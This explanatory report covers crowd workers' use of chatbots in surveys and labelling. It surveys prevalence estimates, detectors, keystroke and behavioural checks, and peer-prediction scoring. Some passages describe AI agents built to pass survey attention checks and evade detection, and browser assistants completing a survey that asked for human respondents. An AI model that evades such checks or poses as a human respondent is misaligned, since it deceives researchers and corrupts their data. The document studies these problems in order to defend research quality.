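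The Mechanical Turk figure is less certain, because the five typed summaries are too few to estimate the false positive rate well. At the stricter cutoff, if the false positive rate were 20 percent and the detection rate 97 percent, the estimate would fall from 33 percent to about 16. The Prolific result makes such a high false positive rate less likely, though the two studies used different classifiers.

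*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used several OpenAI models to check whether open-ended answers from seven surveys were AI-generated. Four of the surveys were from 2021 and three were from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so any answer flagged from that year is almost certainly a false positive. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6.16 percent of the 2021 answers and 30.55 percent of the later ones.

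The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows which of the later answers were model-written. The formula gives a true share of 26 percent if GPT-3.5 detected all of them, and 45 percent if it detected 60 percent of them. The figures behind the average range from 18 percent in a Prolific survey to 49 percent in a Mechanical Turk survey about energy.

The energy survey also shows how the correction can fail. GPT-4 flagged 42 percent of the 2021 answers, which makes it a very poor detector, but only 32 percent of the energy answers. With those numbers, the formula gives a negative share of model-written answers, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 flagged nearly half of the same answers.

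The most likely explanation is that false positive rates depend on the survey. Answers about energy averaged 14 words, about half as long as the 2021 answers, and even GPT-3.5's false positive rate varied from 1 to 14 percent across the 2021 surveys. An error rate measured on one set of questions may be badly wrong for another.

Detection rates also change with the models and with how people use them. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took three surveys from before 2020 and had a language model answer each one while imitating individual real respondents. They then set existing detectors to wrongly flag 5 percent of the human respondents. Even the best detector for each test caught only 12 percent of the imitations on average.

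With rates like those, the formula is nearly useless. If a detector flags 8 percent of respondents, the estimated true share is $(8-5)/(12-5)$, or 43 percent. If it flags 7 percent, the estimate is 29 percent. In a survey of 200 people, that is a difference of two flagged respondents. Model-written answers are hardest to detect when the model imitates a respondent, and much easier when it writes from the question alone. Even so, the error rates of the 2023 classifiers shouldn't be applied to workers in 2026.

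### What workers say they do

Researchers can ask workers directly instead of using a detector. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 percent of surveyed Prolific participants reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions.

*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), a Stanford business school article about the research, reports that the team surveyed about 800 people and promised that admitting model use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer open-ended questions, about a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than a tenth said they did very often.

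The 34 percent is close to the 33 to 35 percent that Veselovsky and colleagues found on the same platform, but the two figures measure different things. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated how many workers used a model on one particular task. Zhang, Xu and Alvero counted people who had ever used one for this kind of question, including those who seldom did. For example, if the quarter who sometimes used a model did so for one answer in ten, and another 9 percent did so for nine in ten, only about 11 percent of all answers would involve a model.

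Some people will also have hidden their use of a model. In their second Prolific study, an experiment on preventing model use, Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 workers whose pasted text carried a trace of ChatGPT's web page, or who had finished faster than anyone could plausibly read and type. Only 11 of the 31 admitted using a model, even though the team had promised to pay them regardless. Many workers in that experiment had been asked not to use one, so they had more reason to hide it than people answering a general question about their habits. Still, 34 percent is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of the share of people who had ever used a model this way.

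The most common reason people gave Zhang, Xu and Alvero for using a model was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, which suggests that workers are not only trying to raise their hourly rate. Many said they turned to a model when the instructions were unclear, so the clearer instructions that worker advocates ask for might also reduce model use. Those who never used a model often said that using one would be cheating or would do the research a disservice.

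Newer Prolific members, men, Black respondents, Republicans and people with degrees were more likely to report using a language model to answer. Even if the overall rate were modest, a survey could therefore get a smaller share of self-written answers from some groups than from others.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In the 2023 study, workers summarised a text, and a classifier built for that task checked the summaries for machine-written prose. None of the newer measurements repeats this design. Most of them come from surveys, where the answers are shorter and often concern the respondent's own views. Most also rely on how people enter their answers, because researchers trust the detection of machine-written prose less.

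Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, posted a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They paid $1.25, again $15 an hour, and accepted only US workers with approval rates above 98 percent. They suspected respondents of using a model if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted into every open-ended question, or admitted using one. On Prolific, 8 percent of respondents met at least one of these criteria, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

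The Prolific figure is four of 50 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. A ten-minute version of the survey, also on Prolific, had one suspected case among another 50 people. The Mechanical Turk figure is 41 of 49, far too high to be due to sampling chance, but about 41 percent of the respondents there had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been running many accounts. The admissions are also doubtful because, as Xu and Malkin point out, someone clicking at random will sometimes click "yes".

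Their results on time are weak evidence about whether a chatbot saves a given worker time. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, which seems to contradict the idea that workers use chatbots to finish sooner. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison is mostly between two platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific.

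A larger study of Prolific found a similar rate. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* draws on keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. Software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked each flagged answer against the keystrokes to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9 percent of participants had submitted answers that they apparently had not typed, despite measures to deter this. That 9 percent may include people who got their answer from another person or a website rather than a language model.

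Pasting alone is much weaker evidence of chatbot use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some had plainly used a chatbot, and one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Others may have looked up a word or moved their own sentences around. In the 2023 Prolific study, the classifier flagged only 55 percent of those who copied text, so the pilot's 45 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share who used a chatbot.

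At the other extreme, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, marked all 456 comments from a Prolific survey as human-written. The researchers had invited comments, and someone in a hurry can write very little or skip an optional box. The result is encouraging about comments, but it is weak evidence about longer answers that people must write to be paid.

Researchers have also begun looking for AI agents, programs that can open a survey in a browser and complete it. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to people in person, to several agents, and to respondents on seven platforms. They kept only the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. One checked for unnatural typing, and others used transparent text that only a program would read.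 Of the 211 people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests.

On Prolific, 6 percent failed, not significantly more than among people tested in person. On Mechanical Turk, reached through CloudResearch's standard service, 41 percent failed. The other five platforms ranged from 8.6 percent (Verasight) to 19.6 percent (a Qualtrics panel). Every agent given simple instructions failed, so it is reasonable to assume a detection rate of 100 percent for such agents. With that rate, the correction formula gives 3.7 percent for Prolific and 39.5 percent for Mechanical Turk. Some people online may have failed because they pasted or looked up answers, which those tested in person had less chance to do. The researchers say their tests may miss someone who writes part of an answer and gets a model's help with the rest.

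A study that Prolific paid for found even less chatbot use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of 124 completed by people. Andrew Gordon of Prolific, the lead author, thinks even the Mechanical Turk cases were mostly older scripted bots, not chatbots. The flagged responses showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure.

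Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an agent that passed ordinary survey checks, declined to collaborate on the study. He objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test the tool. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) questions the evidence that AI contamination of surveys is substantial. PNAS rejected the reply, which declares that one author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Those two, Gordon and David Rothschild, also helped write the 2023 study that estimated a third of Prolific workers were using models. The positions are compatible, because a platform can have almost no automated respondents and still have many people who paste in a paragraph from ChatGPT.

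The table sets the studies that measured a rate on Prolific or Mechanical Turk side by side.

| Study | Date | What counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Summary flagged by a classifier | | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Summary flagged by a classifier | 33–35% | |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Answer apparently not typed | About 9% | |
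| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Suspicious pasting, or an admission | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Published October 2026 | Failed any of five tests for agents | 6% | 41% |

Both studies that tested Mechanical Turk and Prolific together found far more suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk, as did the study that Prolific paid for. The ranking is therefore much more certain than any single percentage. It also fits older evidence that Mechanical Turk had more careless and dishonest respondents long before chatbots.

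The Prolific column goes from a third to under a tenth, but the studies differ too much to show that chatbot use fell. People have less reason to use a chatbot for two sentences about drones than for a 100-word summary of a clinical trial. The 2023 classifier could flag a summary regardless of how it was entered, whereas the newer checks would mostly miss an answer retyped from a phone. The larger of the 2025 keystroke studies also tried to deter cheating, which the 2023 study did not. Prolific may also have become better at removing workers who use chatbots, but these studies can't separate that from the other changes.

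*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a recent review, still puts reported model use at nearly one third in crowd tasks that involve a lot of writing. That may well be true, and the share could now be higher because models have improved, but the best direct evidence is a single task from the summer of 2023. None of these studies measured model use at the contractor firms that sell human-written text to AI companies, where the tasks are often longer and the pay and supervision are different.

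## Can model-written answers be prevented or detected?

Requesters can reduce model use, but no tested measure reliably stops it. In the main experiment, asking workers not to use chatbots and making chatbots inconvenient to use cut the estimated share of model-written answers by about two-fifths. Detection has improved a great deal since then. The best detectors rarely flag human writing as model-written, but they can miss most of the text from a new model. A flag is therefore stronger evidence that a model wrote an answer than a clean result is that a person did.

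### Nine versions of one task

On 23 July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had 720 Prolific workers summarise medical abstracts. They had used the same task three weeks earlier to estimate that about a third of workers relied on a model. This time they randomly assigned workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three kinds of request with three levels of hurdle.

The version with no request said only that the researchers expected good summaries and would inspect some of them. An indirect request asked workers to summarise the abstract "in your own words". A direct request told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would monitor for it. One hurdle showed the abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy its text into a chatbot. The other disabled copying and pasting. The table gives the share of model-written summaries, estimated with a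 classifier that the team had trained for this task.

| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request alone lowered the estimate from 27.6 to 24.0 percent, and the image alone lowered it to 21.5 percent. Together they lowered it to 15.9 percent. Each estimate comes from only about 80 workers, so comparisons between individual conditions are uncertain. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval is 21.0 to 34.6 percent with no measures and 18.6 to 29.6 percent with the direct request alone.

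Averages over whole rows and columns are steadier. The image lowered the estimate by an average of 7.6 percentage points, disabling copying and pasting by 7.0, the direct request by 5.8, and the indirect request by 1.9. In the team's own analysis, only the indirect request's effect was not statistically significant.

The true reduction may have been larger, because the classifier's false positives would keep the estimate above zero even if no worker used a model. If the classifier had the error rates assumed for the earlier Prolific study (9 percent of human summaries wrongly flagged, 97 percent of model-written ones correctly flagged), the true share would be about 21 percent with no measures and 8 percent with both the direct request and the image, a fall of more than three-fifths. This correction is rough, because the formula is meant for counts of flagged answers and these estimates are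 averages of probabilities.

Hurdles probably work by removing the time a chatbot saves. When a task had a hurdle, workers who apparently used a chatbot did not finish significantly faster than the rest. Knowing that researchers track chatbot use on these platforms did not significantly affect whether workers used one.

### What the measures cost

The direct request made the summaries slightly worse by one measure. In the 2025 journal version, Veselovsky and colleagues report that workers who received it kept 5.8 percent fewer of the keywords the researchers had listed for each abstract's participants, treatment and outcome. They suspect that the request made workers wary of copying phrases from the abstract, which is an honest way to write a summary. Rewording can lower the score by losing a keyword, so a reader might not have found these summaries any worse. None of the preventive steps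 made the summaries significantly more varied.

The request also seems to have made workers less willing to admit using a model. With the direct request alone, the share who admitted it fell from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate of use fell much less steeply. These workers had just read a warning about monitoring, so they may not have trusted the promise of payment. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers showed strict signs of using a model (an impossibly fast finish, or a trace of ChatGPT's web page in pasted text), but only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 workers admitted it without showing those signs or being flagged by the classifier.

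Disabling copying and pasting also removes some of the best evidence that a worker used a chatbot, such as traces of ChatGPT's web page in pasted text. With pasting disabled and a direct request not to use a model, no workers showed the strict signs of model use, but the classifier still estimated it at 15.8 percent.

Disabling copying and pasting had a worse side effect in Xu and Malkin's 2025 Mechanical Turk survey about drones. Suspected model use fell from 84 percent to at least 27.5 percent, though the figures are not strictly comparable because Xu and Malkin had to judge the second by other signs. But 29.4 percent of respondents now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining data. Another 13.7 percent left no record of keystrokes, which suggests that they had tampered with the page. Workers who did not intend to do the task found other ways to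 avoid it. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it.

They also tried a polite request on Prolific, where respondents are more careful. They explained that the study needed real people's opinions and had respondents agree to answer without AI. Suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none. A difference this small could be due to chance, but the request takes almost no effort.

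### Hurdles after 2023

In September 2023, two months after the experiment, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to accept images, so workers could get around text shown as an image by uploading a screenshot. Other tools can now read selected text on a page without any copying. Uploading a screenshot still takes slightly more effort than pasting text, but nobody has repeated the 2023 experiment to measure how much of its effect remains.

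Assistants that act in the browser also weaken the ban on pasting. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial assistants to complete their drone survey, with 30 attempts at each of three versions.

| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
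| Request not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Disabling copying and pasting stopped Perplexity's assistant but not Claude's. Asking respondents not to use AI stopped all of Claude's attempts and most of Perplexity's, although this request had less effect on human workers in 2023 than either hurdle. In its seven completed attempts, Perplexity's assistant chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI. Gemini's assistant never completed the survey, because it read in the consent form that the researchers wanted human answers.

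Such refusals depend on how a company trains its assistant, so a worker could switch to one that is less likely to refuse. They also don't affect a worker who pastes a single question into an ordinary chatbot. Still, a sentence addressed to the worker may now influence the software too, which is a new reason to include one.

Researchers now tend to combine several measures. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had 321 Prolific workers judge whether the writers of Reddit posts were in distress. Their instructions prohibited AI, and their software blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of a post. Workers also had to pass a practice round of ten posts, and each batch of 30 contained three attention checks. Anyone flagged during practice could not continue, and if the software flagged someone later, the researchers discarded that person's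 judgement of the post.

The screening flagged 38 percent of the people who started, but this is a poor estimate of how many wanted to use a chatbot, because people also copy text for other reasons. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7 percent of respondents copied or pasted something at least once, and the researchers did not consider one instance alone suspicious. A strict rule may be justified in a study that depends on personal judgement, but it also excludes some honest people, and those who stop to look things up may be among the more careful.

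### Why a detector built for one task did well

In 2023, a classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues trained for their own task detected ChatGPT's summaries far better than GPTZero, a general detector, did. A general detector has to work on text of any subject, length and style, and a dry summary of a clinical trial may resemble machine writing even if a person wrote it. Veselovsky's team trained theirs on human and model-written summaries of the same 16 abstracts, so most of the differences between the two groups came from who had written the text.

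To use this method, a requester needs answers to the same task that could not have been written with a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues had several hundred from 2019. For a new task, the requester would have to collect such answers under supervision.

A trained detector also goes out of date. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on these texts and set each one to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written abstracts.

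Detectors tested on the same model they were trained on had a median detection rate of 99.9 percent. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still did well on most of its new ones, but they detected only 26.6 percent of abstracts by GPT-5 and 3.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of their predecessors. A detector trained on GPT-4 alone detected at most 0.6 percent of the text from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. Veselovsky and colleagues trained their classifier on ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it would probably be useless against current models without retraining.

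Running many detectors at once is not a good solution. Nakajima and Mizuno combined all 23 and flagged any abstract that at least one detector flagged. This caught nearly all the model-written abstracts, but also 11.9 percent of the human ones. Each detector makes few mistakes, but they make them on different texts. If the mistakes were fully independent, the rate would be

$$1 - 0.99^{23} \approx 0.21$$

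or 21 percent. One detector trained on text from all 23 models kept false flags to 0.8 percent, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

### General detectors in 2025 and 2026

Good commercial detectors now very rarely flag human writing as model-written. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 human abstracts through Pangram, which some journals and conferences use to screen submissions, and it wrongly flagged one. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, a 2026 comparison of seven detectors, ranks Pangram first and GPTZero second. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, detected model-written text well but flagged more human writing.

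General chatbots have caught up with these specialised products. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models whether a person or an AI had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written documents. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, was right about who wrote the prose only 55 percent of the time.

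These results probably overstate how well the detectors would work on crowd workers' answers. The documents averaged 751 words, whereas a worker may write 100 words for a summary and a dozen for a survey question, and shorter texts contain fewer clues.

Text that a person wrote and a model then rewrote or polished is also harder to detect. The six best models that Desai and colleagues tested recognised a model's involvement in such text 77 to 81 percent of the time. Some of the misses are debatable, since the lightest edits changed only about 2 percent of the words, and many people would still call the result human-written. Whether a detector should flag it depends on whether the requester allows polishing.

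A worker can also put a chatbot's ideas into their own words, which does more harm to an opinion survey than using a chatbot to word their own ideas. Desai and colleagues tested detection on stories that people had written from a model's ideas. The detectors correctly classified nearly all the prose as human, so an ordinary detector would miss such an answer. When asked about the ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified 98 percent as a model's, while the other five leading models identified between 30 and 80 percent.

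Even the best product can fail badly on a new model or an unusual kind of text. Pangram missed most of the Muse-Glimmer abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in mathematical writing, reports that Pangram labelled at most a quarter of passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed, and only 10.8 percent of GPT-6's proofs. The paper's own detector caught 27.4 percent of those proofs at first, and 64.5 percent after retraining with a small number of examples from the new models.

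A detector's false positive rate also depends on which results the requester counts as AI-written. Commercial detectors usually have a "mixed" label between "human" and "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false positive rates when only the "AI" label counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" counted too, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence results both counted.

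### People as detectors

People who often write with chatbots can detect AI-written text as well as the best software. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles. A version of Pangram caught just as many of the AI-written articles but wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the human-written ones. GPTZero caught 85.3 percent of the AI-written articles overall, but only 46.7 percent of the o1-Pro articles that the researchers had altered to avoid detection.

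The readers noticed words that models overuse, formulaic sentences, and vaguely optimistic endings. Readers with little experience of chatbots wrongly took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also thought correct grammar suggested a human, although the human writers made more grammatical mistakes.

A single experienced reader is much less dependable than five. Individually, the five wrongly flagged between 1.3 and 12 percent of the human articles, and one wrongly flagged 30 percent in the batch that included articles by Claude. A requester who relies only on their own judgment could easily make as many mistakes.

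Five readers at $2 each cost $10 per article. Veselovsky and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary, so checking with human readers could cost several times as much as the work itself. It makes more sense for a disputed case or a small sample. Software is much cheaper. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Russell and colleagues tested their readers on text from 2024 models, and it is unclear whether the same readers would recognise the best model-written text of late 2026.

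### Watching how people answer

To detect model-written answers, crowd platforms have mostly turned to monitoring workers' behaviour, a method that does not depend on how a particular model writes. In May 2025, Prolific introduced a check that looks for signs such as pasting and switching browser tabs while someone answers an open-ended question. Gordon (2026), writing for Prolific in *Authenticity checks*, reports that 98.7 percent of the answers the check flagged were inauthentic and that it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of genuine ones. These figures come from Prolific's own tests and don't show what share of model-written answers the check misses.

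In its help page *What are authenticity checks?*, Prolific advises researchers not to use the checks for very short answers or for tasks that require people to research or summarise outside material. People doing research or summary tasks have good reasons to switch tabs and copy text. These exclusions cover a good deal of ordinary crowd work.

Keystroke records can provide stronger evidence, because a researcher can compare the keys someone pressed with the answer they submitted. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that this comparison caught roughly 9 percent of participants. They scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so screening by quality would have kept them. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. But keystroke records miss model-written answers that participants retype,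 and they cast suspicion on anyone who drafts their own answer in another program.

A requester can also ask an odd question. Xu and Malkin asked respondents whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist or technologist, and Alan Turing came up six times. Only one of the other 153 respondents named a scientist or technologist, and most chose a friend, a relative or a performer. Naming a scientist doesn't prove that a respondent used a model, since some people would like to meet Turing, but a cluster of such answers suggests that something is wrong with the sample.

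### How many honest workers a check penalises

Even a small false positive rate can flag many honest workers when a requester checks a whole crowd. Suppose 1,000 workers each write one answer, 100 of them use a model, and the check catches 90 of those. The table shows how many of the 900 honest workers it would also flag.

| False positive rate | Honest workers flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
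|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Pangram on scientific abstracts) | Fewer than 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.6% (Prolific's own figure for its check) | 5 | 6% |
| 1% (a common setting in research) | 9 | 9% |
| 9% (a high estimate for the 2023 classifier) | 81 | 47% |
| 11.9% (23 detectors combined) | 107 | 54% |

The figures in the last column get worse as model use becomes rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 workers used a model, a check with a 0.6 percent false positive rate would flag 18 of them and about six honest workers, so a quarter of its flags would be wrong. Prolific's figure of 98.7 percent would not hold in such a study, because it depends on how many inauthentic answers were in the test. Requesters therefore have the most reason to double-check flags on platforms where few people cheat.

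Workers face these checks repeatedly. At a false positive rate of 0.6 percent, an honest person who completes 200 checked tasks has a 70 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a worker who always drafts answers in another program may trigger the same check repeatedly, while most people never do. A few honest workers would then be flagged often, which the average rate doesn't show.

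A worker whose answer is wrongly rejected loses the fee and may also lose access to later tasks. Two such rejections in 100 tasks would exclude the worker from a survey like Xu and Malkin's, which required an approval rate above 98 percent.

Prolific tells workers that a flag is a signal for the researcher to review and is sometimes wrong. A flag doesn't put a permanent warning on the account, but the worker may be temporarily unable to take studies, and support staff can't shorten the restriction. A worker whose submission is rejected must first appeal to the researcher who rejected it, much as on Mechanical Turk. A requester could avoid most of this harm by paying for flagged answers and leaving them out of the analysis, as Xu and Malkin did when they paid everyone regardless of suspicion. That costs little when few answers are suspect, but it gives dishonest workers no reason to stop.

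### Automated respondents

Westwood showed in 2025 that a fully automated respondent can pass standard survey checks. Attention checks were designed to catch careless people by giving them a simple instruction, which a language model can easily follow.

In tests for Prolific, Gordon compared several checks on 125 people and on five AI agents that each took a survey 25 times. Ordinary attention checks caught only 32 percent of the agents' attempts and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the people. A set of visual illusions caught every agent but wrongly flagged 29 percent of the people. Recording mouse movements worked much better, catching 94 percent of the agents' attempts and wrongly flagging 4 percent of the people, although the right cutoff is likely to vary between surveys.

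Prolific's check for bots, launched in February 2026, made no mistakes in this test, but with only 125 people, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent. Prolific also designed the most challenging of the five agents, which was its attempt to build a respondent that avoids detection. Westwood's complaint to Retraction Watch that outsiders can't test the check is fair, but publishing exactly how it works would also help people defeat it.

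### Scoring labels when there is no text

Text detectors don't help when a worker only picks a label or a number. For these tasks, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to find workers who copy a model's labels, even when the right answers are unknown. Their method is a form of peer prediction, which scores each worker by how well their answers match other workers' answers.

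Rewarding workers simply for agreeing with each other would favor those who copy the same chatbot, because their answers match almost perfectly. The requester therefore has a model label the items too, and looks only for agreement that the model's labels can't explain. If the model calls ten comments toxic and two workers both call the same four harmless, both have probably read the comments.

To score worker $i$, the method picks an item $q$ and another worker $j$ who also labelled it. It then picks a second item $q'$, labelled by $j$, to which the requester's model gave the same label $k$. The score for that draw is

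$$T(x_{i,q},\, x_{j,q},\, k) - T(x_{i,q},\, x_{j,q'},\, k)$$

where $x_{i,q}$ is worker $i$'s label for item $q$. $T$ is 1 if two labels count as agreeing and 0 if they don't. Two labels count as agreeing if, among items that the model labelled $k$, workers give them to the same item more often than chance would produce. In a yes-or-no task this usually just means that the labels are the same. The final score averages many such draws and weights each model label by how common it is.

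The first term rewards agreement about the same item. The second subtracts the agreement expected between labels for different items. A worker who calls everything toxic gains nothing, because their labels match other people's equally often whether the items are the same or different.

Take six comments that the requester's model labels toxic. Ana calls the first three toxic and Ben the first two, and they call the rest harmless. Cal and Dee copy the model and call all six toxic. Averaging over every possible draw gives these scores:

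| Pair | Agreement on the same comment | Agreement across different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Cal and Ben | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cal and Dee | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Cal and Dee score zero here, although they would be the best pair of workers if judged by simple agreement. Ana and Ben score well despite disagreeing about one comment.

The example works perfectly because Cal and Dee's chatbot gives the same labels as the requester's. In practice the labels will differ, and Zhang and colleagues prove two results under different assumptions. The strong version assumes that, once the requester knows their own model's label, the label from a worker's chatbot adds almost no information about the right answer or about the label from another worker's chatbot. Under that assumption, no form of cheating can raise a worker's expected score by more than a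 small amount.

The weaker assumption is that, after allowing for the requester's model, the labels of two careful people are more closely related than those of a person and a chatbot, or of two chatbots. This assumption is enough to protect against simple cheating, in which a worker labels some items honestly and copies or guesses the rest. It does not cover a worker who forms an honest opinion and then adjusts it to fit the chatbot's.

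Zhang and colleagues tested both assumptions on two sets of human labels. Mechanical Turk workers had judged 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and Prolific workers had said which answer they preferred in 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The strong assumption generally failed, even when the requester and the cheating workers used the same model. The weaker one held when they used the same model, but often failed when they used different ones.

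The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters that copied GPT-4's labels, guessed at random, or usually gave the most common answer. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Peer prediction without a model's labels | The new method |
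|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On the social media comments, the new method barely improved on ordinary peer prediction. The improvement was large for preferences between chatbot answers, the most open-ended of the tasks and a kind of data that companies use to train models. The new method was also steadier. In the worst tenth of trials on those preferences, it scored 0.77 or lower, while ordinary peer prediction scored 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing. The new method usually beat ordinary peer prediction even when the requester had a model's labels for only half the items.

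The simulated cheats might be easier to detect than real ones, since they copied every label from a model that the requester also had. A requester who doesn't know which chatbot workers use can repeat the scoring with several chatbots and keep each worker's lowest score. Zhang and colleagues also sketch a version of the method for written answers, which uses GPT-4 to turn each text into a list of 19 features, but they describe it as a first step.

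Some of the real workers scored below the average cheat. They may have cheated too, or had unusually difficult items, but a person with sincere, uncommon tastes would also score low, because the method detects effort only where other people share the judgement. A requester can reasonably use the scores to decide whose work to check more closely, but withholding pay over a low score would punish honest disagreement in the tasks where it is most likely.

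## Do model-written answers damage evaluation data?

Model-written answers can damage evaluation data even when each one is better than what the worker would have written alone. Veselovsky and colleagues ran an experiment with 720 workers on Prolific. The summaries that their classifier flagged as model-written kept 40.1 percent of the key terms in the original abstract, compared with 31.2 percent for the rest. But the flagged summaries were much more alike, with a homogeneity score of 45.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for the rest.

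### What the two measures capture

The key terms identify each abstract's participants, treatment and outcome. In the 2019 experiment that the task came from, the share of these terms kept in a summary correlated closely with people's ratings of quality.

Key-term retention is still a rough proxy. One of the abstracts describes a Danish study of 537,303 children that found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A summary claiming that the vaccine caused autism could keep every key term and score full marks. Longer summaries also have room for more terms, and copying whole sentences is the safest way to keep them.

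But the bias towards copying should have helped the human summaries. In the team's earlier Prolific study, among workers who copied text, 29 percent of the summaries classified as human took at least a fifth of their wording from the abstract, compared with 9 percent of those classified as model-written. A better reason for doubt is that the score's link with quality was found in human summaries. A person who keeps the key terms has probably read the abstract carefully, whereas a chatbot keeps them without any effort by the worker.

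The homogeneity measure compares every pair of summaries of the same abstract by the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, allowing for gaps. For example, "The vaccine did not cause autism in Danish children" and "The vaccine did not raise autism rates in children" have nine words each and share seven in order, so they would score 7/9, or 78 percent.

Part of the difference in homogeneity comes from the classifier, which picks out summaries that resemble ChatGPT's and therefore tend to resemble one another. But *References Matter* (2025) reports the same pattern in summaries whose authorship was already known. Summaries by different models varied far less than summaries by different people, especially in meaning and sentence structure. Workers who each used a different chatbot would therefore restore only some of the lost variety.

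*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also found model-written summaries less varied. They were more coherent and concise than human reference summaries, but the human ones were more informative and more faithful to the facts. The Prolific workers' low keyword score may therefore reflect hurried work more than a limit on what people can do.

### What happens to opinions

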